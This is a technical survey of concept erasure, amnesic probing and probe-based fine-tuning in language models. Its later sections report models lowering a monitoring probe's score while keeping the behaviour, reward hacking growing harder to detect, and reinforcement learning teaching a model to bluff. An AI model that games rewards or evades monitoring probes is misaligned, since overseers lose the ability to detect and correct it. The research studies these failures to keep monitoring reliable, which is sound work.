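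This guarantee applies only to a perfect solution, which training may not find. Simai and colleagues also assume that everything in h apart from the attribute is independent of it, but their biography experiment aims to remove gender and keep profession, which are correlated. Their simulations suggest that small violations of this assumption do little harm. On BERT vectors of the biographies, they report a better trade-off than Obliviator's, even though Obliviator used the profession labels and their method did not. This result is promising, but it rests on audits of the finished vectors rather than on the theorem.

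### Faces and chest radiographs

The incompatibility theorem of He and colleagues implies that an attribute can be independent of the representation across a whole population but still recoverable among examples with the same task label. To see how much this matters for linear erasure, they audited LEACE and TC-LEACE on image vectors. They fitted each eraser on one set of people, trained attackers on a second and tested them on a third. Each attacker was a logistic regression or a neural network with two hidden layers. In the population-wide audit, the attacker's only input was the vector. In the conditional audit, its input also included the task label, and they measured its AUROC only among examples with the same label.

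Their radiograph experiment used 19,237 images from a New Zealand hospital. The permitted task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to remove was the presence of a chest tube. Of the 1,423 images with a tube, 1,253 also showed a collapsed lung, so the diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUROC of 0.886. The table shows results for RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest radiographs.

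| AUROC | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, population-wide | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, within diagnosis groups | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Collapsed lung, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, nonlinear probe | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, a linear probe trained and tested on the fitting data scored exactly 0.5, and the population-wide attack reached 0.804, less than the diagnosis alone would allow. Within diagnosis groups, however, the attacker still detected the tube with an AUROC of 0.771. This was above the 0.578 threshold for a detectable leak, which He and colleagues had set by shuffling the tube labels in the attacker's training data. A hospital relying only on the first two results would wrongly conclude that the vectors revealed nothing beyond the diagnosis.

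In the population-wide audit, TC-LEACE also appears to leak more than LEACE, although the two are almost equal within diagnosis groups. TC-LEACE preserves much more task performance, with the linear probe losing 0.042 instead of 0.176. Most of LEACE's loss comes from treated patients. Before erasure, the linear probe ranked an image with a collapsed lung and a tube above an image with neither in about 95% of pairs. LEACE lowered this to about 61%, and TC-LEACE to about 89%.

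Neither method stops a nonlinear attacker. Fitting the eraser on the published vectors themselves helped somewhat. After TC-LEACE, a linear attacker then did no better than chance within the diagnosis groups, but a neural network still reached an AUROC of 0.655. A different method, which subtracts the overall difference between the groups with and without a tube, raised the neural network's AUROC within diagnosis groups from 0.877 to 0.944.

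These results come from one pair of labels at one hospital, and He and colleagues had explored the data before fixing their hypotheses. Each test set contained only 34 images with a tube but no collapsed lung, so the result for patients without a collapsed lung is especially uncertain. Two other encoders gave a similar pattern.

The second experiment covers many more cases, with 85 pairs of labels and four encoders. It uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels such as "smiling" and "high cheekbones". After LEACE, linear attackers on new people reached only 0.538 to 0.554. Within task groups, however, the best attackers averaged between 0.860 and 0.900, depending on the encoder. LEACE had left at least 91.5% of the original advantage over chance.

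Here a population-wide audit using a neural network would have found the leak, since the network scored 0.863 to 0.903 without the task label. Population-wide and conditional results differed by about 0.003 on average, because most label pairs were weakly associated. TC-LEACE's advantage was also limited to strong associations. For the most strongly associated third of the pairs, it removed about two thirds of the linear probe's loss on comparisons between people with different attribute values. Over all 85 pairs, the improvement was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Auditing within task groups is therefore most useful when the task and the attribute are closely linked, as they are in the hospital data.

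### Information that the model may not use

An audit shows that a new classifier can recover the attribute, but the model's own classifier may ignore that information. Elazar and Goldberg wrote that the decisions of such models "likely condition on" demographic attributes, but recovery alone does not establish this. Johansson mentions a 2019 follow-up by Barrett and colleagues, including Elazar, that challenged their conclusions on other grounds.

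Whether a new classifier can recover an attribute matters less when the aim is a fair decision by one fixed model. In the biography experiment of Ravfogel and colleagues, a linear last layer predicted people's professions from BERT's vectors. INLP roughly halved the average gap between men and women in how often the model recognised their profession correctly, from 0.184 to 0.095, while profession accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. A nonlinear attacker that recovered gender from the same vectors would not contradict this improvement, because the linear last layer cannot apply the attacker's rule.

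The objection does not hold when other people will train models on the vectors. Gonen and Goldberg give the example of a hiring model that learns from biased decisions to favour certain applicants. Even without access to a gender direction, it could learn to prefer words that lean male and extend this preference to similar words. Their audit shows that the debiased vectors would allow this, but not that any existing model does it.

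Whether the original model used the attribute doesn't matter for privacy. He and colleagues consider a hospital that receives shared image vectors and knows from its own records which of its patients had a chest tube. The hospital trains an attacker on those patients' vectors and applies it to the vectors of other hospitals' patients. He and colleagues therefore recommend testing nonlinear attackers within each task group before release. They advise against relying on linear erasure if such attackers are a realistic threat, and suggest nonlinear erasure within task groups, or restrictions on who may obtain the vectors and how they may use them.

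## Tests of behaviour after removal

To test whether a model uses an attribute, amnesic probing removes the attribute and checks whether the model's predictions get worse. The conclusion depends on how precise the removal is and what researchers compare the result with.

### Amnesic probing and its controls

Elazar and colleagues tested six attributes of words in BERT: syntactic dependency (a word's role in the sentence, such as subject), fine part-of-speech tag, coarse part-of-speech tag, named entity, whether the word begins a phrase, and whether it ends one.

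1. Train a linear probe on BERT's last-layer vectors. If it cannot beat the majority class, there is nothing to test.
2. Remove the attribute with INLP.
3. Feed the edited vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer and measure its accuracy.
4. Remove the same number of random directions from the original vectors. If this does as much damage, there is no evidence that BERT uses the attribute.
5. Attach the correct attribute value (the gold label) to each edited vector and retrain the word-prediction layer. If accuracy does not recover, INLP removed more than the attribute.

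The table gives accuracies in per cent for the test in which BERT could see the word it had to predict. Before removal, word-prediction accuracy was about 94%.

| Attribute | Directions removed | Probe / majority class | Word prediction after INLP | After random removal | With gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency | 738 | 76.00 / 11.44 | 7.05 | 12.31 | 73.78 |
| Fine tags | 585 | 89.50 / 13.22 | 12.31 | 56.47 | 92.68 |
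| Coarse tags | 264 | 92.34 / 31.76 | 61.92 | 89.65 | 97.26 |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.53 / 86.09 | 83.14 | 92.56 | 96.06 |
| Phrase start | 36 | 85.12 / 59.25 | 94.21 | 93.75 | 96.96 |
| Phrase end | 22 | 83.09 / 58.51 | 94.32 | 93.86 | 96.93 |

Elazar and colleagues conclude that dependency, part of speech and named entities matter for word prediction at this layer, and that phrase boundaries do not. They also report almost no correlation between probe accuracy and the behavioural effect of removal (rank correlation about 0.09, p = 0.871).

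That correlation uses raw probe accuracy, which is misleading for named entities because always guessing the majority class is already 86.09% accurate. Ranking the attributes by the probe's gain over the majority class instead gives a correlation of 0.77 with the fall in word prediction. Six attributes are too few to trust either value. The size of the fall is also hard to interpret, because the more directions were removed for an attribute, the larger the fall was. Elazar and colleagues decline to rank the attributes by importance for this reason. Their best evidence that probe accuracy can differ from how much the model uses an attribute is the result for phrase boundaries.

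The kinds of mistake BERT made are more informative than the overall fall in accuracy. With the target word masked, removing coarse part-of-speech tags lowered accuracy on conjunctions from 78.01% to 4.28% and on determiners from 82.29% to 16.64%, but on nouns only from 42.91% to 34.26%. Random removal left accuracy on determiners at 83.53%. After the tags were removed, BERT put content words where function words belonged, such as "say" in place of "of". Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the removal and 3,982 times afterwards. One would expect this pattern if BERT had lost part-of-speech information, and general damage would not obviously produce it.

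Removing an attribute at one layer does not keep it out of later ones. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part-of-speech tags from one of the first seven layers, without masking the word, new probes on the later layers came within 6 to 13 points of the accuracy reached without removal. INLP removes only linearly encoded information, and the later layers apparently used what remained to make the tags linearly readable again.

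### A reproduction with more precise removal

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the test for dependency and the two kinds of tag, and compared INLP with mean projection and LEACE. Word-prediction accuracy before removal was 94.12%.

| Attribute | Method | Directions | After removal | After random removal | With gold labels |
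|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency | INLP | 779 | 8.74 | 4.67 | 87.06 |
| | Mean projection | 41 | 79.49 | 93.98 | 96.75 |
| | LEACE | 41 | 86.82 | 93.71 | 96.58 |
| Fine tags | INLP | 765 | 14.60 | 4.86 | 92.23 |
| | Mean projection | 45 | 65.39 | 93.85 | 96.81 |
| | LEACE | 45 | 70.96 | 94.01 | 96.83 |
| Coarse tags | INLP | 240 | 72.95 | 90.21 | 96.56 |
| | Mean projection | 12 | 86.87 | 94.05 | 96.80 |
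| | LEACE | 12 | 90.18 | 93.95 | 96.79 |

For dependency and fine tags, random removal did more damage than INLP, so Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude that INLP cannot establish a link between the attribute and BERT's behaviour. The conclusion is right, but the result does not show that INLP's directions matter less than random ones. BERT's vectors have only 768 entries, so 779 random directions span the whole space and removing them leaves nothing. The word-prediction layer then predicts the same word every time, and the accuracy of 4.67% is presumably how often that word is correct. Elazar and colleagues got the same 4.67% with hidden words after removing 820 directions, whether the directions came from INLP or were random.

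INLP's 779 directions overlap, so they remove less. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues measured the rank of the test vectors, which is the number of independent directions they contain. For dependency, INLP lowered the rank from 739 to about 110, while mean projection lowered it by 12 and LEACE by 31. The control therefore removed everything, while INLP left about 110 dimensions. Removing 629 random directions would have been a fairer comparison. (The rank counts are only approximate. For coarse tags, the rank apparently rose by 17 after mean projection, which is impossible in exact arithmetic.)

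Mean projection and LEACE remove so few directions that removing the same number at random hardly affects BERT, but both methods still clearly reduce its word-prediction accuracy for all three attributes. This is evidence that the directions separating the class means matter more to word prediction than random directions do. INLP provides similar evidence for coarse tags, but not for the other two attributes.

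The experiment does not show how much BERT relies on dependency, because the damage varied with the erasure method. Mean projection reduced performance by 14.6 points and LEACE by 7.3, although both equalise the class means and a new probe reached 14.33% accuracy after either one, about three points above the majority class. *LEACE* reports a similar result for part of speech. Erasing it throughout several language models made them much worse at predicting text, by an amount that depended on the method, while erasing a random subspace had little or no effect.

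Removing random directions is a lenient baseline. Elazar and colleagues ran INLP on Hewitt and Liang's control task, in which each word has an arbitrary tag. Removing the directions it found hurt word prediction more than removing random ones, though less than removing those for real attributes. Directions that distinguish words seem to matter for word prediction even when the labels used to find them are arbitrary.

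With gold labels, accuracy after mean projection and LEACE rose above the original 94.12%, because the labels give the retrained layer extra information. Elazar and colleagues found that adding labels to unedited vectors improved accuracy by 3 to 4 points, so a method that removes only the label should reach about 97% or 98%. Mean projection and LEACE came close to this. INLP reached only 87.06% for dependency, so it destroyed other information the retrained layer needed. However, retraining shows what a new layer can do with the label, and the original layer may have worked differently.

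The reproduction covers one model and three attributes, and the published figures come from single runs. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues recommend trying mean projection first, because it is simpler, and adding LEACE if the controls look suspicious.

### When accuracy does not fall

If accuracy stays the same after removal, the model may still have used the attribute. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) tested this on a task where they knew which features determine the answer. The model must judge whether a sentence implies a second sentence that differs from it in one phrase. "She ate an apple" implies "She ate fruit", but "She didn't eat an apple" does not imply "She didn't eat fruit". The answer depends on how the two phrases are related and on whether the context reverses the direction of inference.

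One RoBERTa model solved 79.79% of these problems. Removing the phrase relation with INLP changed its accuracy by +0.06 points, removing the context feature by −0.09, and removing the combination of both by +0.32. Rozanova and colleagues then removed the correct answer itself. A probe's accuracy for the answer fell from 78.05% to 40.56%, but the model's own accuracy fell by only 1.57 points. (A second RoBERTa model lost 16.53 points in this test.)

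These results are hard to reconcile with a linear final classifier, because a linear classifier that still gets 78% right is a linear probe for the answer, which INLP should have made impossible. Either the classifier is not effectively linear, or INLP's last probes missed a direction that the classifier uses. Rozanova and colleagues suggest that the vectors contain the same information many times, and that INLP removes too few directions when an attribute has only two or three values. Phrase boundaries also have two values, so the lack of an effect in BERT is weaker evidence than it appears.

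"Interventional Probing in High Dimensions" introduces "mnestic" probing, which reverses the removal experiment by keeping only the directions found by the probes and deleting the rest. Accuracy rose quickly and steadily as directions for the answer or for the combined features were added back. Keeping random directions gave erratic results, and as few as three sometimes gave the same accuracy as the full vector, so a single random baseline can mislead. Because accuracy always recovers once enough directions are back, only the speed of the recovery is informative.

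### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured how fully an edit changes the target attribute and how well it preserves other attributes. To do this, they trained validation probes on unedited vectors from separate sentences and applied them to the edited vectors. They also tested counterfactual edits, which give the attribute a different value instead of removing it.

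Let P be the validation probe's distribution over the attribute's k values after the edit, and let δ be the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. The measures are

completeness of a counterfactual edit = 1 − δ(P, all probability on the new value),

completeness of a removal = 1 − (k / (k − 1)) δ(P, equal probabilities),

intervention selectivity = 1 − δ(Q after, Q before) / m,

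where Q is the probe's distribution for an attribute that should not change, and m is the largest change possible. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness C and selectivity S, 2CS / (C + S), so an edit that does well on only one of them scores poorly.

Canby and colleagues tested the methods on verb agreement in BERT. In "The boy with the keys ___ the door", the subject "boy" requires "locks", not "lock". The target attribute was the grammatical number of the subject, and the edits were meant to leave the number of the noun just before the verb ("keys") unchanged. The two attributes are correlated in ordinary text. Canby and colleagues removed this correlation from the validation probes' training data but kept it in the data used to fit the edits, where it would usually be present in practice. The table shows each method at its most reliable setting in the last layer.

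| Method | Kind of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear, counterfactual | 1.000 | 0.716 | 0.835 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear, counterfactual | 0.892 | 0.399 | 0.552 |
| AutoAttack | Nonlinear, counterfactual | 0.843 | 0.369 | 0.514 |
| PGD | Nonlinear, counterfactual | 0.734 | 0.390 | 0.509 |
| INLP | Linear, removal | 0.331 | 0.779 | 0.464 |
| RLACE | Linear, removal | 0.296 | 0.778 | 0.429 |

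The three nonlinear methods change the vector, within a distance limit, so that a neural-network probe predicts the new value. Strengthening an edit generally increased completeness and reduced selectivity. No method was reliable in every layer. The nonlinear edits were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. INLP and RLACE came last in nearly every layer.

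AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP but moves the vector across their boundaries instead of onto them, so the difference in reliability cannot come from the classifiers. Canby and colleagues point out that a subject can be plural, but no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural. A vector without number therefore corresponds to no input, and a validation probe has not been trained on anything like it.

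This explanation is plausible, but it implies that low completeness may partly reflect a problem with the measurement. About 70% of the test subjects were singular. If a validation probe assigned a 70% probability to singular when it had no evidence, even a perfect removal would have a completeness of only about 0.60. The measure may also favour counterfactual edits, because a large enough edit can make a probe predict the intended value even if the edited vector doesn't resemble any natural one.

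The behavioural results are better evidence for counterfactual edits than for removal, because a counterfactual edit should produce a specific wrong answer, while removal should only lower accuracy, which many kinds of damage could also do. BERT originally chose the correct verb form in 98.62% of cases. At most settings, AlterRep's counterfactual edits lowered this by nearly 100 points, so BERT almost always chose the form that fits the opposite grammatical number. General damage would have moved accuracy towards 50%, since BERT was choosing between two forms.

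*LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, tests LEACE only on medical symptoms, which can be absent, and calls erasure ill-defined for a change from one gender or occupation to another. This distinction does not affect LEACE's guarantee, but it does affect how to interpret a behavioural test. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) explains that removal can test whether a model uses a concept, but not how the model uses it.

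*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies Canby and colleagues' measures to four counterfactual methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the much smaller Pythia-70M. It includes no removal method in that comparison, so it does not show whether removal is also less reliable in those models.

### Which parts of a probe's direction affect behaviour

A model's behaviour may depend on a probe's direction without depending on everything the probe reads. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They told the model to answer factual questions falsely with "True" or "False", and took the vector just before its answer at layer 20. A sparse autoencoder rewrote this vector as a combination of 16,384 features, each with a direction dᵢ and an activation fᵢ. They ranked the features in two ways:

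- by alignment with the probe, |w·dᵢ|, where w is the probe's weight vector;
- by how strongly a small change in fᵢ changes the difference between the model's scores for "True" and "False".

Only 2 of the top 16 features, and 12 of the top 100, appeared in both rankings. Tiwari and colleagues then deleted sets of features by subtracting fᵢdᵢ from the vector for each feature, and counted how often the answer flipped. They also trained a mask to select the features that contribute most to the probe's actual score, which takes the features' activations into account.

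| Deleted set (16 features each) | Answers flipped (%) | Relative shift in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by the mask | 17.6 | 0.399 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1 | 0.049 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1 | 0.164 |
| Most sensitive for the answer | 5.4 | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8 | 0.002 |

Deleting the features most aligned with the probe changed the probe's score more than deleting the shared features did, but flipped half as many answers. Deleting a larger set of 54 shared features flipped 26.9% of answers. The model always answered "True" or "False", so the flips did not come from a breakdown of its output.

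The title overstates the result. Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the direction affects behaviour, and the 16 features selected by the mask account for nearly all of the effect. The experiment mainly shows that a feature's alignment with the direction is a poor guide to its importance, because alignment ignores how active the feature is. Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge this. The features also control something simpler than honesty. Of 90 flips among 800 statements, 86 went from "True" to "False", and the share of factually correct answers fell from 40.3% to 33.0%.

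The evidence comes from one model, one layer and one autoencoder. A second test, with a probe for code that cheats on its tests, failed because the autoencoder preserved only 26% of the probe's signal. Deleting features changed the probe's score on the reconstructed vectors but hardly affected it on the original ones.

*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe using one direction was informative in BAGEL, an image-and-text model, but editing that direction or several others had no spatially selective effect. The same kind of edit worked in Chameleon-7B. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend using probes to generate hypotheses and interventions to test them.

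### When the attribute and the task are correlated

A more precise eraser reduces accidental damage, but it cannot separate an attribute from a task that is correlated with it. For example, a representation might have two entries, s and a, where s is the task label plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, and a is the attribute label z. Both labels are −1 or +1 and balanced, with κ = 0.8. A clean classifier predicts the task label from the sign of s alone and is right 84.1% of the time.

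The covariance of s with z is 0.6, so LEACE replaces s with s − 0.6z and sets a to zero. Among the 80% of examples where the labels agree, the average of s moves from ±1 to ±0.4, and the clean classifier's accuracy falls to 71.3%. Mean projection gives the same result. As with INLP on clean classifiers, someone using amnesic probing would wrongly conclude that the classifier used the attribute.

Neither control would reveal the mistake. In a representation with hundreds of entries, removing one random direction would usually do little harm. Attaching the gold label for z would raise a retrained classifier's accuracy to 88.8%, above the original, because z helps to predict the task label. In the BERT results, too, accuracy fell clearly after the removal, changed little under the random control, and rose above its original level after retraining with the gold label.

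Linear guardedness requires this shift in s when the labels are correlated, so the shift is not a flaw in LEACE. At κ = 0.5, s has no covariance with z, so LEACE does not change s. If the labels are uncorrelated in the data used to fit and test the edit, a fall in a linear classifier's accuracy is therefore much better evidence that the classifier used the removed attribute.

Researchers can't arrange this for part of speech and word prediction, because a word largely determines its part of speech. A vector that identifies the word "and" also reveals that it is a conjunction. Making part of speech unpredictable therefore makes words harder to distinguish, whether or not BERT represents part of speech separately. The drops in accuracy show that word prediction depends on the directions that separate the classes, but they don't show that BERT computes the class in order to choose the word.

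In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) illustrate the problem with a model that uses "walk" 30% of the time, always in the plural, and "go" 70% of the time, always in the singular. One axis of its representation encodes grammatical number and the other encodes the verb. Deleting the number axis is the correct edit, but the number can still be inferred from the verb, so all 0.88 bits of information about number remain. The only projection that removes this information also deletes the verb.

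Guerner and colleagues change the test by combining the number component of one vector with the verb component of another, as if the two were independent, and measuring information under this artificial distribution. Under it, deleting the number axis counts as complete removal. By this standard, a single direction found with LEACE contained a large share of the information about verb number in English, and removing it left other information relatively intact. They could also control the number of the verbs that two language models generated by changing the component along that direction, but the same approach failed for grammatical gender in French.

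## Fine-tuning language models with a probe as the training signal

INLP, mean projection and LEACE edit the vectors of a trained network. Researchers can also use a probe to train the network itself, for example so that a language model writes fewer toxic responses. The probe usually stays frozen during this training, unlike the adversary in adversarial removal, which keeps learning.

It is good if a new probe can still predict the attribute after fine-tuning, whereas in an audit of an erased representation this showed that the removal was incomplete. Researchers want fewer toxic responses, but they also want to detect the ones that remain. The model may also need to represent the attribute to behave well. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that must recognise a request as harmful in order to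 refuse it.

### Two ways to train on a probe's score

Let π(y) be the probability that the model produces the output y, and s(y) the probe's score for the activations that go with y. The average score is Σ π(y)s(y), and by the product rule its gradient with respect to the model's weights is

Σ s(y)∇π(y) + Σ π(y)∇s(y).

The first sum changes how often the model produces each output, and the second changes the score of a given output. Fel and colleagues derive a more general version for reinforcement learning.

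Suppose a model gives a toxic response with a score of 0.9 half of the time and a polite one with a score of 0.1 the other half. The average score is 0.5. If training reduces the toxic response to 10% of the time, the average falls to 0.18. It also falls to 0.18 if both responses stay equally common but their scores drop to 0.3 and 0.06. The training objective has the same value in both cases, although only the first reduces toxicity.

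Adding the score to the loss lets gradients pass through the probe into the layers below it, which adds the second sum to the gradient. If the model trains on fixed texts instead of its own outputs, the penalty contributes only the second sum, so it does not directly make any output less likely.

**Using the score to rank or reward outputs** leaves only the first sum. The probe determines which outputs training should make more likely, and no gradient passes through it. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) uses probes to label preference data. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses probe scores as rewards in reinforcement learning to reduce false statements, though its probes use attention and are not linear. Goodfire, which did that work, reports that the probe could still serve as a monitor after training.

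In both cases the probe's scores can drift, because the activations change whenever the weights do. Computing the scores with a frozen copy of the original model avoids this, since a given text then always gets the same score. Training can then lower the average score only by changing what the model writes. Researchers can also retrain the probe regularly. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (Nanda, 2026) lists this option for both methods.

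### Why a lower score does not establish removal

Let the penalty be p, the probability of the attribute according to a frozen linear probe with weights w and intercept b. Its gradient with respect to the activation h is

∂p/∂h = p(1 − p)w.

The gradient of the penalty with respect to the activation h always points along the probe's weight vector w, though its size depends on h. The penalty therefore does not push the activation in any direction perpendicular to w, even if the attribute is also encoded there.

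The attribute can also remain encoded along w itself. If training subtracts the same multiple of w from every activation, all scores fall by the same amount, but the differences between activations don't change. For example, let w·h + b be 1 and 3 for two toxic responses and −3 and −1 for two polite ones. After a shift of −5, the values are −4 and −2 for the toxic responses and −8 and −6 for the polite ones. The average penalty has fallen from 0.50 to 0.035, and the probe now classifies all four responses as polite. But its AUROC is still 1, and moving its cutoff from 0 to −5 restores perfect accuracy. Even a single round of INLP removes more than this, because it gives every example the same score.

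Real training doesn't necessarily produce such a uniform shift. It changes activations only through the weights, and a change in the weights can move different activations in different directions. The penalty may also make the model less toxic. The argument shows only that a lower score is not enough to conclude that the attribute is gone. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) is one of several studies in which models could lower a probe's score without losing the behaviour the probe was supposed to detect.

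### Toxicity in Gemma-3-1B

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) tried both methods on Gemma-3-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. They used a version without alignment training because the usual chat version rarely gives toxic responses. They prompted the model to respond to toxic comments from online discussions.

Each probe was a logistic regression fitted to 500 responses. Its input was the average of the layer 20 activations over all the words of a response. A separate RoBERTa-based text classifier scored each response from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as toxic.

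In the ranking method, the original model wrote five responses to each of 10,000 prompts. The response with the lowest probe score became the preferred one, y⁺, and the one with the highest score became the rejected one, y⁻. The model then trained on these pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

−log σ(β log[π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − β log[π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)]).

Here π₀ is the original model, σ is the logistic function and β = 0.1. The loss falls when the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. For comparison, Wehner and Fritz also built pairs by ranking the responses with the text classifier.

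In the penalty method, the model learned to predict the words of 10,000 comments from the same collection, and the loss was

prediction loss + λp.

The baseline was the same training without a penalty. In versions with ten probes, Wehner and Fritz averaged the probes' scores for ranking and used the probes in turn for the penalty.

After training, they measured the AUROC of the frozen probes used in training, two held-out probes, and two probes retrained on the new model's activations.

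| Training | Share of toxic responses | AUROC, training probes | AUROC, held-out | AUROC, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier | 0.11 | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 0.14 | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 0.15 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Supervised, no penalty | 0.38 | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Supervised, one probe | 0.35 | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Supervised, ten probes | 0.35 | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

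Before training, the share of toxic responses was 0.23 in the DPO experiment and 0.22 in the supervised one. DPO with one probe lowered the share to 0.14, and toxicity remained easy to detect. DPO with the text classifier lowered it further, to 0.11, but retrained probes then detected toxicity with an AUROC of only 0.770. The toxicity comparison favours the text classifier, because it both ranked the training pairs and judged the final responses.

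Supervised training made the model more toxic with or without the penalty, since the training texts included toxic comments. The penalty lowered the final share only slightly, to 0.35, compared with 0.38 without it. It also slightly lowered the AUROC of the training probes, from 0.974 to 0.942 with one probe and to 0.958 with ten. Retrained probes reached 0.973 and 0.957, about the same as without the penalty.

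The gradient argument fits these results. Wehner and Fritz describe the penalty as averaging the activations over all tokens (words or parts of words) in a training batch before applying the probe. With N tokens in the batch, the gradient for each token's activation is p(1 − p)w/N, so the penalty pushes toxic and harmless text in the same direction by the same amount. Wehner and Fritz suggest that the scores became smaller but stayed in much the same order, and that a lower cutoff would therefore restore most of the accuracy.

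A stronger penalty didn't reliably help. A separate test with ten probes varied λ from 1 to 1,000 and tried three ways of combining the probes. The share of toxic responses ranged from 0.32 to 0.42, compared with 0.40 without a penalty, and it did not fall steadily as λ rose.

### Why preference training may keep toxicity detectable

Wehner and Fritz expected training against a probe to make the probe less reliable, and were surprised that toxicity stayed more detectable after DPO with probes than after DPO with the text classifier. They hypothesize that the model has to distinguish preferred from rejected responses, and that when a probe has chosen them, the model can do so using the features the probe detects. Training would therefore tend to preserve those features. The text classifier's rankings would not have this effect, because they do not depend on the model's activations. A penalty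 in the loss, by contrast, can directly reduce what the probe detects.

The hypothesis is plausible but untested. In both versions, the DPO loss uses only pairs of finished responses, not probe scores, so any difference must come from which responses the probe and the classifier selected. Training on the classifier's rankings may also have made the remaining toxicity harder to detect in another way. The classifier supplied the toxicity labels for the probes, and this training may have removed the responses it scored as clearly toxic. The remaining toxic responses would then be closer to its cutoff of 0.5 and harder for any probe to separate from the others. Repeating the comparison on pairs that the probe and the classifier rank the same way would help test the hypothesis.

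The measurements are also noisy. Wehner and Fritz ran each experiment with one random seed and measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so the fall from 0.23 to 0.14 is a difference of nine responses. Assuming the two sets of responses are independent, that difference has a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points. For the three-point difference in supervised training, the standard error is about 6.8 points, so the data don't establish that the penalty helped there. Two runs without a penalty differed by almost as much, at 0.38 and 0.40.

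Using ten probes instead of one had little effect on toxicity, but it raised the AUROC of the held-out probes after DPO from 0.938 to 0.994. The average cosine similarity between the probes' weight vectors was only 0.25, so moving an activation against one probe's direction changes the score of another probe with an equally long weight vector only about a quarter as much. Even so, Wehner and Fritz see little need for several probes when researchers can retrain a probe after fine-tuning.

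Toxicity is visible in the output, so a text classifier can provide a good training signal without a probe. Probes would be more useful for attributes such as dishonesty, which is hard to recognise from the text alone, but this experiment did not test such attributes. Wehner and Fritz also could not determine whether DPO had changed the process that leads to toxic responses or only made such responses rarer.

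Fel and colleagues tested other tasks and models with up to 32 billion parameters. The original probe stayed largely reliable when no gradient passed through the score. In reinforcement learning against reward hacking, where a model earns reward without doing the task as intended, letting gradients through made the original probe much worse at detecting the hacking, even though the hacking decreased. A retrained linear probe could detect it again. To reduce harmful responses, they took a direction from the class means and computed the scores on a frozen copy of the original model. This worked better than training against continually updated probes and kept harmfulness easier to detect.

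### Frozen and retrained probes after reinforcement learning

A frozen probe can become inaccurate even if no one trains against it. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) used probes only to examine models before and after reinforcement learning, not to compute the reward.

Bottman and Oblomkov gave a model with 3 billion parameters a list of facts and rules and asked whether a statement followed from them. The model received a reward of b for answering "derivable" without a valid proof, whether or not the answer was true. It received r for answering "underivable", but only if it also listed everything that did follow and a program accepted the list. If the model initially produces an acceptable list with probability p, its average reward for answering "underivable" is pr. When pr is less than b, reinforcement learning can therefore teach the model to answer "derivable" even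 when this is false, which they call bluffing.

Before reinforcement learning, they fitted a linear probe to predict the true answer from the activation at the end of the prompt, and it was 99% accurate. They then applied this frozen probe to the trained models and fitted a new probe to each. The table shows some of the runs on problems with short proofs. "Honest" is the share of underivable cases in which the model gave the right answer.

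| pr/b | Honest (%) | Retrained probe, accuracy (%) | Frozen probe, accuracy (%) | Frozen probe, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 | 97.5 | 50.8 | 0.916 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 97.5 | 64.2 | 0.976 |
| 0.93 | 35 | 98.3 | 87.1 | 0.999 |
| 0.95 | 85 | 98.3 | 95.0 | 0.999 |
| 3.00 | 100 | 99.6 | 99.2 | 1.000 |

In ten runs the model ended up answering "derivable" almost every time. Retrained probes were still 97.5% to 98.8% accurate in these runs, so the activations still distinguished true from false answers. The frozen probe's accuracy fell to between 50.8% and 72.5% because the scores of the underivable cases had risen, and most were now above the old cutoff. Its AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.99, so it still ranked most derivable cases above underivable ones.

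The frozen probe's direction had probably become less suitable, as well as its cutoff. If the scores in each class were normally distributed with equal spread, its AUROC of 0.916 would allow an accuracy of about 84% with the best cutoff, but the retrained probe in the same run reached 97.5%. Reporting the frozen probe's AUROC alongside both accuracies helps to distinguish a shifted cutoff from a changed direction. However, retraining can introduce errors of its own, as it did in Jayabahu's experiments.

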